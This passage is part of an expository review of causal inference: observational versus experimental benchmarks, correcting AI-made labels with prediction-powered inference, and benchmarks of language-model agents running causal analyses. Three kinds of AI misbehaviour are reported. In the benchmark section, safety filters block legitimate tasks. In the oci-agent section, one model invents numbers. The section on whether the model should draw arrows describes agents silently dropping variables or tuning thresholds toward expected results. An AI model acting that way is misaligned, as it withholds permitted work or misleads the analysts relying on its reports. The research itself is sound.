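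In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794, and got close to that figure with propensity scores. Imbens and Xu later reanalysed the data with a range of modern methods. With the CPS data, every method gave a positive effect, and several came close to $1,794. When they kept only comparable people, the estimates clustered around the trial's figure for that group, $1,911. With the PSID data, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they kept only comparable people, the estimates were all negative, while the trial's figure for that group was $306. The margins of error were too wide to establish a real difference.

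Imbens and Xu then ran a negative control, estimating the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The randomised comparison gave roughly zero. Every method using survey controls gave a large loss, with both the CPS and the PSID, even when Imbens and Xu restricted the data to comparable people. The main CPS analysis could still be unconfounded, because it adjusts for 1975 earnings and the negative control cannot. But someone without the trial would have had good reason to distrust the CPS estimate, which happened to be right. Imbens and Xu call the CPS result an apparent outlier. Even with the CPS controls, estimates for particular kinds of men ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial.

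Their example of a study that passes is a survey of lottery players that included six years of earnings before the win. A long record of the outcome captures much of how the groups differ and provides good control outcomes. LaLonde's data remain a standard test, used most recently for Chou and colleagues' language-model agent.

### Advertising on Facebook

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) doesn't have the small samples, few variables and crude methods that might explain LaLonde's result. It analysed 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, with a median of about 7 million users each. In each experiment, Facebook had randomly kept some users from seeing an advertisement. The researchers left these users out and compared people who saw the advertisement with people who were eligible to see it but didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including Facebook's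 own prediction of how likely each user was to respond.

The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the share of people who acted:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

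Double machine learning's estimates differed significantly from the experiment's for about three quarters of the outcomes. The adjustment usually reduced the error in the raw comparison, but not nearly enough. Errors tended to be smaller, though still large, when the campaign aimed at new customers, when few people would have acted without the advertisement, and when more users had not seen it.

Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Each time someone opens the page, an auction determines whether they see an advertisement. An algorithm had therefore selected people partly for their likelihood of buying, but the predictions and rival bids it used were gone because the platform does not normally keep them. A study of any system that uses AI to decide who gets what may have the same problem.

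### Drug trials and their emulations

Results in medicine are better. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded largely by the US Food and Drug Administration, imitates drug trials using insurance records. Wang and Schneeweiss report on 32 trials in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team translated each trial's design into a study of people starting one drug or another, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and registered the plan before comparing the drugs' outcomes.

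The emulations' results had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results, and 66 percent of the estimates fell inside the corresponding trial's confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 among the 16 trials whose design the team could imitate closely and 0.53 among the other 16. These results warrant caution because the team had chosen trials that looked feasible to imitate, and it defined "closely" only after doing the work.

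Some failures arose because the two studies asked different questions. In one trial of inhalers, 38 percent of patients were already on three drugs, and joining the trial could mean giving one up, which doesn't happen when a patient starts an inhaler in ordinary care. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* traced much of the disagreement to such withdrawals, to drugs that take a long time to work, and to treatments that began in hospital, where insurance records don't show prescriptions. Other failures look like confounding. The SAVOR-TIMI trial found that a diabetes drug did no better than placebo at preventing heart problems, with a hazard ratio of 1.00, while the emulation gave 0.81. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the emulation compared the drug with another one, and patients on an expensive new drug may be wealthier than patients on a cheap old one.

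Predicting a trial's result before it is known is a harder test. The Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) presented predictions for seven trials, six of which now have results. Each figure below is a ratio of risks, odds or rates between two treatments, except in the last column, which gives the gap between trial and emulation divided by its standard error. Values in that column beyond about 2 in either direction are hard to attribute to chance.

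| Trial | Trial result | Emulation | Emulation before adjustment | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| GRADE | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.97 | −2.6 |
| SEPRA | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.49 | −0.8 |
| SOUL | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.70 | −0.1 |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.79 | −2.1 |

SOUL is the most impressive case because adjustment moved the estimate from 0.54 almost exactly to the trial's result. PRONOUNCE provides little evidence because the trial stopped early and its confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79. The estimate for COBRRA-VTE missed the trial's result even though the team had classed it as a close emulation, so closely matching a trial's design doesn't guarantee matching its result.

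*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for close emulations. On average the emulations were neither too high nor too low, but only 59 percent came within 20 percent of the trial's estimate. This matters because doctors and regulators have to rely on individual studies. Some matches were poor partly because the patients differed. In two studies that used veterans' records, nearly 99 percent of the patients were men, compared with 66 percent in the trial.

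Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from mismatched designs rather than an inherent weakness of observational analysis. Their evidence is thin, because the design features in their final statistical model accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in disagreement. Chance and hidden confounding could explain much of the rest. They also note that only about a third of the studies had registered a protocol, and that researchers who already know a trial's result may not publish an emulation that fails to reproduce it.

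The contrast with the other two cases is probably due partly to which groups were compared. RCT-DUPLICATE mostly compared patients starting one drug with patients starting another for the same condition. LaLonde's survey controls had little in common with the trainees, and Facebook's algorithm selected people based on how they were likely to respond.

The RCT-DUPLICATE team now proposes using such comparisons to calibrate new studies. The analyst first emulates a completed trial and measures how far the emulation's result is from the trial's. The analyst then applies the same data and methods to a question that no trial has answered, and checks whether the conclusion would hold if the new estimate were off by a similar amount. For example, a study of a blood thinner after hip replacement could serve as the benchmark for one after knee replacement. The procedure assumes that the second study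 is off by about as much as the first, which nobody can test without running a trial of the second question. This assumption is more plausible when moving from hip to knee replacement than when moving to patients who have already had a clot and would otherwise take a different drug.

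## Using AI predictions as measurements in a causal study

The estimates so far depend on the records being accurate. But a hospital's recovery figures may come from a language model applied to discharge notes, just as the wealth figures in Daoud and colleagues' study of development projects came from a model applied to satellite images. Errors in AI-made labels can bias the estimated effect, whether the labels are used for the outcome, the treatment or a confounder.

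### How an accurate model can create an effect

Suppose a drug does nothing, and 60 percent of patients recover with or without it. A language model labels the notes of 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients. It labels every untreated patient correctly, but it labels 40 treated patients as recovered when they were not, perhaps because doctors write more hopeful notes about patients on a new drug. The model labels 98 percent of patients correctly, yet the drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 4 percentage points. Labelling more notes would only make this false result look more certain.

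This is differential measurement error, in which the errors differ between the treatment groups. If the model overestimated recovery by 4 points in both groups, the errors would cancel. Equal error rates in both groups usually shrink the estimated effect. For example, if the model correctly labels 90 percent of recoveries and 90 percent of non-recoveries in each group, a true effect of 10 points will look like 8.

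Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, derive the largest bias that a given accuracy allows:

largest bias = (share of labels that are wrong) / (share of cases in the smaller group)

In the example, this is 0.02/0.5, or 4 points. If only a tenth of the patients had taken the drug, the bias could reach 20 points with 98 percent accuracy.

Wrong conclusions are common in practice. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used 18 language models to label texts for 37 social science tasks, then ran 2,361 hypothesis tests on the labels. Even with the best models, about a third of the conclusions were wrong. High accuracy and careful prompting did not prevent this, and the risk was no lower on tasks where human experts agreed. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect, a researcher could have found a false one by choosing a particular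 model and prompt. Newer models may make fewer errors, but as the formula shows, a low error rate is reassuring only if the effect is much larger than the bias those errors could cause.

### Labels for confounders and treatments

When the label is a confounder, even purely random errors can reverse a result. In the earlier hospital example, the drug raised the recovery rate by 10 points among patients of equal severity. Suppose the hospital never recorded severity, and a model infers it from the admission notes with 90 percent accuracy, making errors unrelated to treatment or recovery. The expected figures are:

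| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mild | 101 of 130 recovered (78%) | 292 of 370 recovered (79%) |
| Labelled severe | 189 of 370 recovered (51%) | 68 of 130 recovered (52%) |

After adjustment for the labels, the drug appears to worsen outcomes by about 1 point. This comparison is still confounded, because 40 of the 130 treated patients labelled mild are severe cases, as are 10 of the 370 untreated patients labelled mild.

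A researcher could instead adjust for the whole text, using a neural network to turn it into numbers. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) points out that this black-box adjustment makes a lack of overlap hard to notice. For instance, if some notes mention the prescription, the network can identify those patients as treated, and no comparable untreated patients remain. The paper's method breaks the text into more interpretable features and keeps a small set that predicts treatment. In tests with yes-or-no confounders, it recovered simulated effects more accurately than the alternatives.

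Text can also be the treatment, as in a study of whether politeness makes a message more persuasive. Making a message more polite may also make it longer, so the researcher has to control for the rest of the text without controlling for politeness. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) has a language model write versions of a text that differ in the chosen quality, measures how strongly each version shows it, and removes information about that quality from the numbers used as controls.

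### Prediction-powered inference

If people label some of the cases by hand, researchers can measure the model's errors and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. For an average, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the model's prediction, the X̃ᵢ are the N unlabelled cases, and the Xᵢ are the n hand-labelled cases, whose true values are Yᵢ. The first term is the model's average prediction, and the second is its average error.

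Suppose a model labels 30 percent of 50,000 discharge notes as describing a complication. On a random sample of 500 other notes, the model labels 31 percent this way, while human readers find a complication in 26 percent. The model's rate is therefore 5 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.30 − (0.31 − 0.26) = 0.25.

The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²₍f−Y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N)

where σ²₍f−Y₎ is the variance of the model's errors and σ²₍f₎ is the variance of its predictions. If the model's 5-point excess consists of false alarms in 6 percent of notes and missed complications in 1 percent, the three possible analyses give:

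| Analysis | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.4 points |
| 500 hand labels alone | 26% | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25% | ±2.3 points |

The corrected estimate is about as precise as 1,400 hand labels would be. The uncorrected one looks far more precise, but its narrow interval is in the wrong place. In each of Angelopoulos and colleagues' applications to real data, the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. They also counted how many hand labels it took to establish a finding:

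| Finding | With predictions | Hand labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in disordered regions | 316 | 799 |
| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| The median activity of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 |

The protein predictions came from AlphaFold. Used without correction, they greatly overstated the association.

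If the predictions are poor, the original method can do worse than hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions by λ, which is chosen from the data. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.26 + λ(0.30 − 0.31). Setting λ = 0 uses only the hand labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. With a very large unlabelled set and the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predictions and true values. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance by only a quarter.

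### What the hand-labelled sample must satisfy

The hand-labelled cases must be a random sample of the study population, or a sample with known selection probabilities. If people label only the clearest notes, they will measure the model's error only on those notes.

The model must also not have learned from these labels, because the guarantee requires predictions made independently of the data used for the correction (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). Adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the hand-labelled sample would break this condition too, because the measured error would be too small. If no ready-made model exists, researchers can use cross-fitting to train one and correct for its errors with the same labels, as Zrnic and Candès do in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They found this more powerful than reserving some labels for training.

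Finally, the hand labels have to be right. If doctors' hopeful notes mislead human readers in the same way as the model, the correction won't remove that error. It helps if the readers don't know who took the drug, although the notes may reveal it.

### Comparing two treatment groups

To estimate an effect, researchers need to correct each group separately. Let P₁ and P₀ be the model's rates in the treated and untreated groups, and E₁ and E₀ its average errors on hand-labelled samples from each:

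effect = (P₁ − E₁) − (P₀ − E₀)

In the example of the useless drug, this gives (0.64 − 0.04) − (0.60 − 0) = 0. A single correction for both groups would subtract the overall error of 2 points from each rate and leave the false 4-point effect unchanged.

Correcting each group separately takes many more labels. If the model's labels differ from human labels on 5 percent of notes in each group, 250 hand labels per group leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the estimated effect, even with unlimited unlabelled notes. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,800 labels per group. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning such studies. The correction fixes only measurement error, so an observational study still has to adjust for confounders.

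When an outcome takes years to appear, researchers may want to use an AI forecast in its place. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) apply a model to each treated patient's measurements before and after treatment and compare the two forecasts. This requires strong assumptions, which fail if, for example, a drug changes a heart tracing without changing the risk of a heart attack that the tracing normally predicts. When researchers can't justify the assumptions, the paper uses prediction-powered inference with a small number of observed outcomes.

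### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar method for social scientists who label documents and then run a regression on the labels. In one of its simulations, the labels were 90 percent accurate, but the regression's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

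Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each document's label with

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction based on the AI label and other information about the document, R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher chooses it for expert labelling. Suppose the researcher chooses one document in ten, and g is 0.8 for a document that contains no hate speech. If the expert labelled it, its new value is 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. Otherwise, its value stays at 0.8. Individual values can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average is right, and regressions that use them are right in large samples.

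The formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimator for treatment effects, with expert labelling in place of treatment. But here the researcher sets the labelling probability π and so knows it exactly, which makes the estimate valid however poor g is. This probability must be above zero for every document, so the method cannot correct labels for documents that were not available when the experts did the labelling.

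For a simple average with equal sampling probabilities, the method is close to prediction-powered inference, but it differs in two practical ways. The researcher can vary π so that experts label more of the documents that are difficult for the model. The method also uses cross-fitting to train g on the expert labels, so it doesn't need a separate model. Egami and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets and found little bias and reliable confidence intervals.

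### The ant experiment

ISTAnt was the first real-world dataset built to test how AI labelling affects an estimated treatment effect. Ants groom one another to remove dirt and infectious particles. Biologists put one of two kinds of particle, chosen at random, on an ant and filmed how much two nestmates groomed it. Experts labelled all 44 usable ten-minute videos without knowing which particle had been used, and Cadei and colleagues took the effect estimated from these labels as the true effect. They then trained 6,480 models on some of the videos and used each model to estimate the effect.

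Even among models with a balanced accuracy above 95 percent, the estimated effect was too high or too low by up to half its true size. When the team labelled only a few videos, choosing them at random gave less bias than choosing particular batches or camera positions.

Rounding the predictions to yes or no made the estimates worse. Suppose a model gives every frame a 40 percent chance of grooming in one group and a 45 percent chance in the other. The difference is 5 percentage points, but if the researcher rounds each prediction, both groups show no grooming.

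The team also compared ways of choosing a model in a realistic case with few labels. The model with the highest validation accuracy underestimated the effect by 18 percent, while the model whose effect estimate was least biased on the validation set underestimated it by 11 percent. Researchers should therefore check the error in each treatment group, although *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) confirms that a small validation set is an imperfect guide.

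These estimates used the models' predictions without the kind of correction described above. Such a correction would have been imprecise because frames from the same video resemble each other. Nine labelled videos are closer to nine independent observations than to thousands.

A follow-up tried to do without labels from the experiment altogether. Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, trained models on a similar ant experiment with different treatments and lighting, then applied them to ISTAnt. They prove that this works if the model's average error is zero within each treatment group and at each level of any variable the analysis adjusts for:

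E[Y − f(X) | T, W] = 0

where T is the treatment and W the adjustment variables. Ordinary training can violate this condition. For example, a model might learn to recognise a dish by the pen marks beside it and associate that dish with little grooming. The team therefore reweighted the training data so that grooming was unrelated to the experimental settings.

Models with ordinary training consistently underestimated the effect or failed to detect it. With reweighting, all five pretrained models gave intervals that the team counted as correct, by the lenient standard of overlapping the interval from human labels by at least a third. Checking the condition in a new experiment requires labelling some of its data.

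Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, went further by not telling the system which behaviour to look for. A neural network described each frame with 4,608 features, and the system searched for those that differed between the treatment groups. In a large enough sample, any feature even slightly related to grooming would differ, so the system selected the feature with the strongest effect, held it fixed, and tested the others again.

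The method found two features: one matched grooming, and the other was a black mark in the background of videos that happened to share the same treatment. Both were real differences in the data, but a person had to recognize that only the first was about ants. The paper recommends using the method to find hypotheses that researchers have missed, then testing them with proper labels.

### Simulated participants

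Some researchers use a language model to replace the people in a study, not just to label what they did. They ask the model to answer as a person of a given age, sex or political view would, with and without the treatment.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested LLMs as substitutes for human participants in an experiment where people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some shown with AI feedback on their credibility. The models could reproduce the presence and direction of an effect, but not reliably its size or how much it varied between groups. That might be enough for choosing which of several messages to test, but not for deciding whether an effect is large enough to justify an intervention or whom the intervention would help.

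*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and Sun, 2026) distinguishes two ways of dealing with errors in simulated human answers. The first is to improve the prompts or the model until its answers resemble human ones. But a model that matches people on past questions may not match them on a new one, especially if the past studies were in its training text. The second is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones statistically, which keeps the estimate valid under explicit assumptions.

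*Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) applies this second approach to a trial that paid 1,000 American adults $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. A language model predicted each participant's outcomes under both payments. The analysis then corrected the predictions within each group, using real outcomes for about a tenth of the sample. Across 14 effects, this reduced the variance by 9 to 43 percent compared with using the real outcomes alone, equivalent to having 9 to 75 percent more real outcomes. The 95 percent intervals contained the full trial's result 94.7 percent of the time.

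How much the predictions improve the precision of the corrected estimate depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. A model that predicted the correct group average for everyone in a group would not improve precision, because its errors would vary as much as the outcomes. Simulating more participants would not change this.

Simulated participants can also help before a study begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) pilots questionnaires on them and uses the model's reasoning to check whether people from different demographic groups might interpret a question differently. If the simulation is wrong, the researchers may reword a good question or miss a bad one, but the study's results still come from people.

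## Letting a language model carry out the causal analysis

A hospital that uses a language model to read its discharge notes might also ask the model whether the drug works. The model could help in three ways. It could supply causal knowledge from its training text, such as the fact that frail patients recover more slowly. It could carry out the study itself by choosing a design, writing the code and reporting an estimate. Or it could help the staff use established methods, leaving the decisions to them.

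Data alone can't show which causal graph is right, so some knowledge has to come from elsewhere, and a language model's training text covers more of the literature than any one expert could read. An agent that runs whole analyses also saves a lot of work. The one that Chou and colleagues built at Netflix has run more than 100 analyses a month since June. Restricting the model to a supporting role saves less work, but it lets a reader trace every conclusion back to data, a known algorithm and assumptions that a person accepted.

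### Causal knowledge from text

Altitude affects temperature, but a table of altitudes and temperatures for various towns might fit temperature affecting altitude equally well. A language model can give the right direction because many texts explain why mountains are cold. *CauScientist* (2026) makes the same argument more generally, noting that training text contains many explicit causal statements.

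Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models answer causal questions by recitation. A model that has learned which words go together can repeat a causal fact from its training text, such as "altitude affects temperature", without being able to work out the answer in a new case. They conjecture that language models succeed at causal questions only where the training text already contained the relevant causal facts. In their tests, the models of the time were weak even at reciting such facts.

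Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, point out that most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so a model that had only memorised facts could still help by filling in the familiar part of a causal graph. But memorisation makes the usual tests misleading. They gave GPT-4 the name of a benchmark dataset and a list of its variables, and asked for the causal arrows between them. Its answers were perfect on three small graphs that researchers had used for years, but it got no arrows right on four graphs from recent papers.

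They then ran a fuller test on the four recent graphs, which experts had drawn for studies published after the models' training data ended. Here a language model questioned step by step, without any data, scored about 0.55 on a graph for Alzheimer's disease, compared with 0.93 on a well-known graph of similar size. As in Li and colleagues' comparison of discovery methods, a perfect score is 1:

| Graph | PC alone | Language model alone | PC with the model's arrows |
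|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

For the last column, Srivastava and colleagues ran the PC algorithm but kept every edge the language model had proposed, even if the data showed the two variables to be independent. The combination beat both the PC algorithm alone and the language model alone on every graph, though all three methods failed on the largest graph, which had 63 variables.

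The results support using language models as imperfect experts, but they can't show what happens when human experts are wrong. Experts drew the reference graphs, and where a study's own data were unavailable, the researchers simulated data from those same graphs. If the experts held a mistaken belief that was also in a model's training text, and the model repeated it, the resulting arrow would count as correct.

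Knowledge from text can also override the data. For *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented two datasets, one in which a drink improved health and one in which it harmed health. They presented each dataset under two brand names, HealthPlus and UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, whichever dataset they were given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four cases. These models are now old, but anyone can repeat the test on a new one.

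### Whether the model should draw arrows

Zheng and colleagues, who include Peter Spirtes, co-inventor of the PC algorithm, say that a language model should not carry out the causal analysis. If a model proposes edges, directions or constraints, an arrow in the finished graph may come from the data, a common belief in the training text, the wording of the prompt or a mechanism the model made up, and nobody can tell afterwards which it was. An agent can cause the same problem through small decisions, such as dropping a variable without reporting it or lowering a threshold until the hidden trait it expected appears.

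They propose five rules for software of this kind:

- The agent's suggestions stay outside the discovery algorithm.
- The user can see every choice of preprocessing, assumption and method.
- Every arrow in the graph leads back to the data, settings and decisions behind it.
- The user can undo any step the agent took.
- Background knowledge becomes a constraint only when a person approves it.

Zheng and colleagues ask what a graph is evidence of, and Srivastava and colleagues ask how accurate it is, so both can be right. A laboratory that wants a shortlist of genes to test may reasonably prefer the more accurate combined method. But a researcher who wants to know whether the data support a textbook belief can't use a graph built partly from that belief.

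The practical difference between the two positions is also smaller than it looks. Zheng and colleagues let an expert adopt a model's suggestion as an explicit assumption, which could put the same arrow in the causal graph. A reader can then find the assumption and challenge it, but this is weak protection if the expert approves whatever the agent suggests.

### A good number from a bad design

When an agent runs the whole study, its estimate may look right even though its reasoning is wrong. Sawarni and colleagues can detect this because their benchmark scores the estimate and the reasoning separately. They tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions and 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model had to set out a complete design, then write code to estimate the effect.

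| Part of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Strategy, such as difference-in-differences | 81.0% |
| Estimand | 74.7% |
| Control variables | 70.7% |
| Every part of the design | 37.9% |
| Estimate inside the reference 95% interval | 83.3% |

In at least 45 percent of cases, then, an acceptable estimate came with a design that the benchmark marked wrong.

The clearest examples are 24 questions about whether home visits by specialists improved young children's cognitive scores. The description listed 25 characteristics, such as birth weight and the mother's education, and did not say that the visits were assigned at random. GPT-5.3 still called each study a randomised trial and listed nothing to adjust for. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused this error. Even so, at least four of these 24 estimates must have come within about 4 percent of the reference,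 since the median error was 4 percent across the 40 questions that called for adjustment and the model chose the right strategy in only 16 of them.

A bad design can still produce an estimate that passes when confounding happens to be weak. Suppose 52 percent of the hospital's treated patients and 48 percent of its untreated patients had been severe cases. An agent that mistook the records for a randomised trial would compare the groups directly and find a benefit of 8.4 points. The right answer is 10, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15, so the agent would pass. In the hospital's actual records, where confounding is much stronger, the same design gives a loss of 14 points. Checking only the estimate from the weakly confounded case would not reveal this error.

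The 37.9 percent is probably too low, because the benchmark accepts only one reference design per question, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that others may be defensible. Some of the errors are partly a matter of naming. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the estimand a "local average treatment effect", while the benchmark's answer was "conditional average treatment effect", meaning the effect for people at the threshold. Many researchers also call that quantity a local average treatment effect. If those 28 answers had no other fault, accepting them would raise the share of correct designs to 54 percent.

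Other errors are harder to excuse. In 42 cases the design left out necessary controls. In another case, the question was whether having more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. The original study used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, since it is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the right treatment and outcome but missed the instrument and adjusted for other variables instead.

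### Where the models go wrong

On other benchmarks, too, models have more trouble choosing the method than computing the answer. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026) tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4 Fast on more than 300 questions. For choosing the method, GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 on real studies, compared with 82 on textbook examples and on simulated data. On real studies, o3 reached 65, but it chose the right controls only about half the time.

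The models often fell back on ordinary regression, which can be misleading. For example, one question in the benchmark is about the effect of education on earnings. People who stay in school longer may differ in ability and family background, so a regression of wages on schooling mixes those differences with the effect of school. The original study instead used the presence of a four-year college in the county as an instrument and estimated that a year of education raises wages by about 14 percent.

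*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models no data and asked them to design studies of 744 real policies from a description. The best model, GPT-5.1, picked the same kind of statistical model as the published study 49.3 percent of the time. Design is again the weak point when agents run their own experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) attributes 94 percent of the errors in its linear tasks to experimental design.

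Language models do much better at causal analysis when the question includes hints. CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, has five versions of each question. The easiest version of a question about Simpson's paradox names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. The best of ten models, o4-mini, averaged 43 percent when it could write code, with 57 percent on the easiest versions and 33 percent on the hardest. People who know enough to give such hints will therefore probably get better analyses than people who don't.

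### Recognising that there is no answer

All of those models now have stronger successors, and *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested some of these successors. The benchmark generates a structural causal model, a table of data from it, and a story that describes its graph. Many of the tables replace important variables with several noisy measurements. For some questions, the graph doesn't identify the answer, and the correct response is to decline to answer.

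In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the permeability of the soil, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion:

subsidy → irrigation ← permeability → erosion, and irrigation → erosion

The question is about the average effect over all farmers, which the graph alone does not identify. The subsidy looks like an instrument, but at best it would give the effect among farmers who irrigate only because of the subsidy.

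Leban and colleagues ran twelve models three times each on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200. The table covers tasks with a right or wrong answer, including the decision to decline. The last two columns give the share of a fixed set of hard tasks that each model got right at least once, and every time:

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Hard, at least once in three runs | Hard, all three runs |
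|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% | 95% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% | 91% | 81% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% | 91% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% | 73% | 58% |

Claude Fable 5.1 lost points on the realistic exam because safety filters blocked some tasks, and the hard exam left out stories that had triggered such a block. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of the top two models.

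Every model could read the graph from the story. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because of an instrument. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Consistency also varied. GPT-5.5 got 91 percent of the hard tasks right at least once but only 64 percent right every time, so one correct answer from it is only limited evidence that the next will be correct.

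Every model did worst at estimating uncertainty. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true effect less than 95 percent of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was centred near the true effect but was too narrow to include it. This is why GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the hard exam, despite being the best at deciding what could be answered.

These results are much better than the older benchmarks would suggest, but the task is also easier in one important respect, because the soil's permeability is described in the story. An agent working from hospital records with no column for frailty has to think of frailty without being prompted.

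### Putting checks around the model

Restricting what a model does can improve its analyses. *Causal AI Scientist*, also presented at ICML, describes an agent that follows a decision tree to choose a method, runs diagnostics on the data, and changes the method if the diagnostics fail. The agent had the best average performance on CauSciBench across several families of models, although some individual models did better with other prompts. Its diagnostics can't establish that an instrument satisfies the exclusion restriction.

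Chou and colleagues' system, oci-agent, divides the work between a person and two software roles that use a language model. The person writes the plan and is responsible for the result. The "actor" runs the analysis in a standard notebook built on tested statistical software, and the "critic" checks the diagnostics for problems.

To measure how much the structure helps, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same plan with different amounts of support on ten simulated datasets. With only the plan, a small sample of rows and the data file's location, the model made up numbers unrelated to the true effects. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten datasets. The full workflow also beat versions in which the model wrote its own code, even when told to use double machine learning. The difference may be smaller for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which did well in CausalDS while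 writing their own code.

The critic then graded estimates from 231 simulated datasets without access to the true effects, and marked 192 of them as satisfactory. These had significantly smaller errors and better-calibrated intervals than the rest. This is good evidence that the critic can detect a lack of overlap, which was the main difficulty in these datasets. The simulations did not test whether it can detect a missing confounder, because every confounder was recorded.

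Chou and colleagues also used LaLonde's job-training data, but the trial's estimate of $1,794 is so famous that a model could repeat it from memory. They therefore resampled the data, renamed the columns and altered the trainees' earnings to change the true effect. The model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of change in the true effect and almost never landed near $1,794, so it was not repeating the published figure. On the disguised data, the full workflow's median error was 19 percent with the CPS controls and 52 percent with the PSID controls. In 19 of the 20 PSID runs, the critic did not certify the result because the groups overlapped so poorly, and that warning may be more useful to a user than the estimate.

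### Auditing the assumptions in a study

A language model can also check someone else's study. Zhang and colleagues turned their list of requirements for difference-in-differences into an automatic audit called ARGUS. For each of eleven requirements, GPT-4o looks for relevant passages in the paper and judges whether the evidence is adequate. If it finds no relevant passage, the answer is "unknown".

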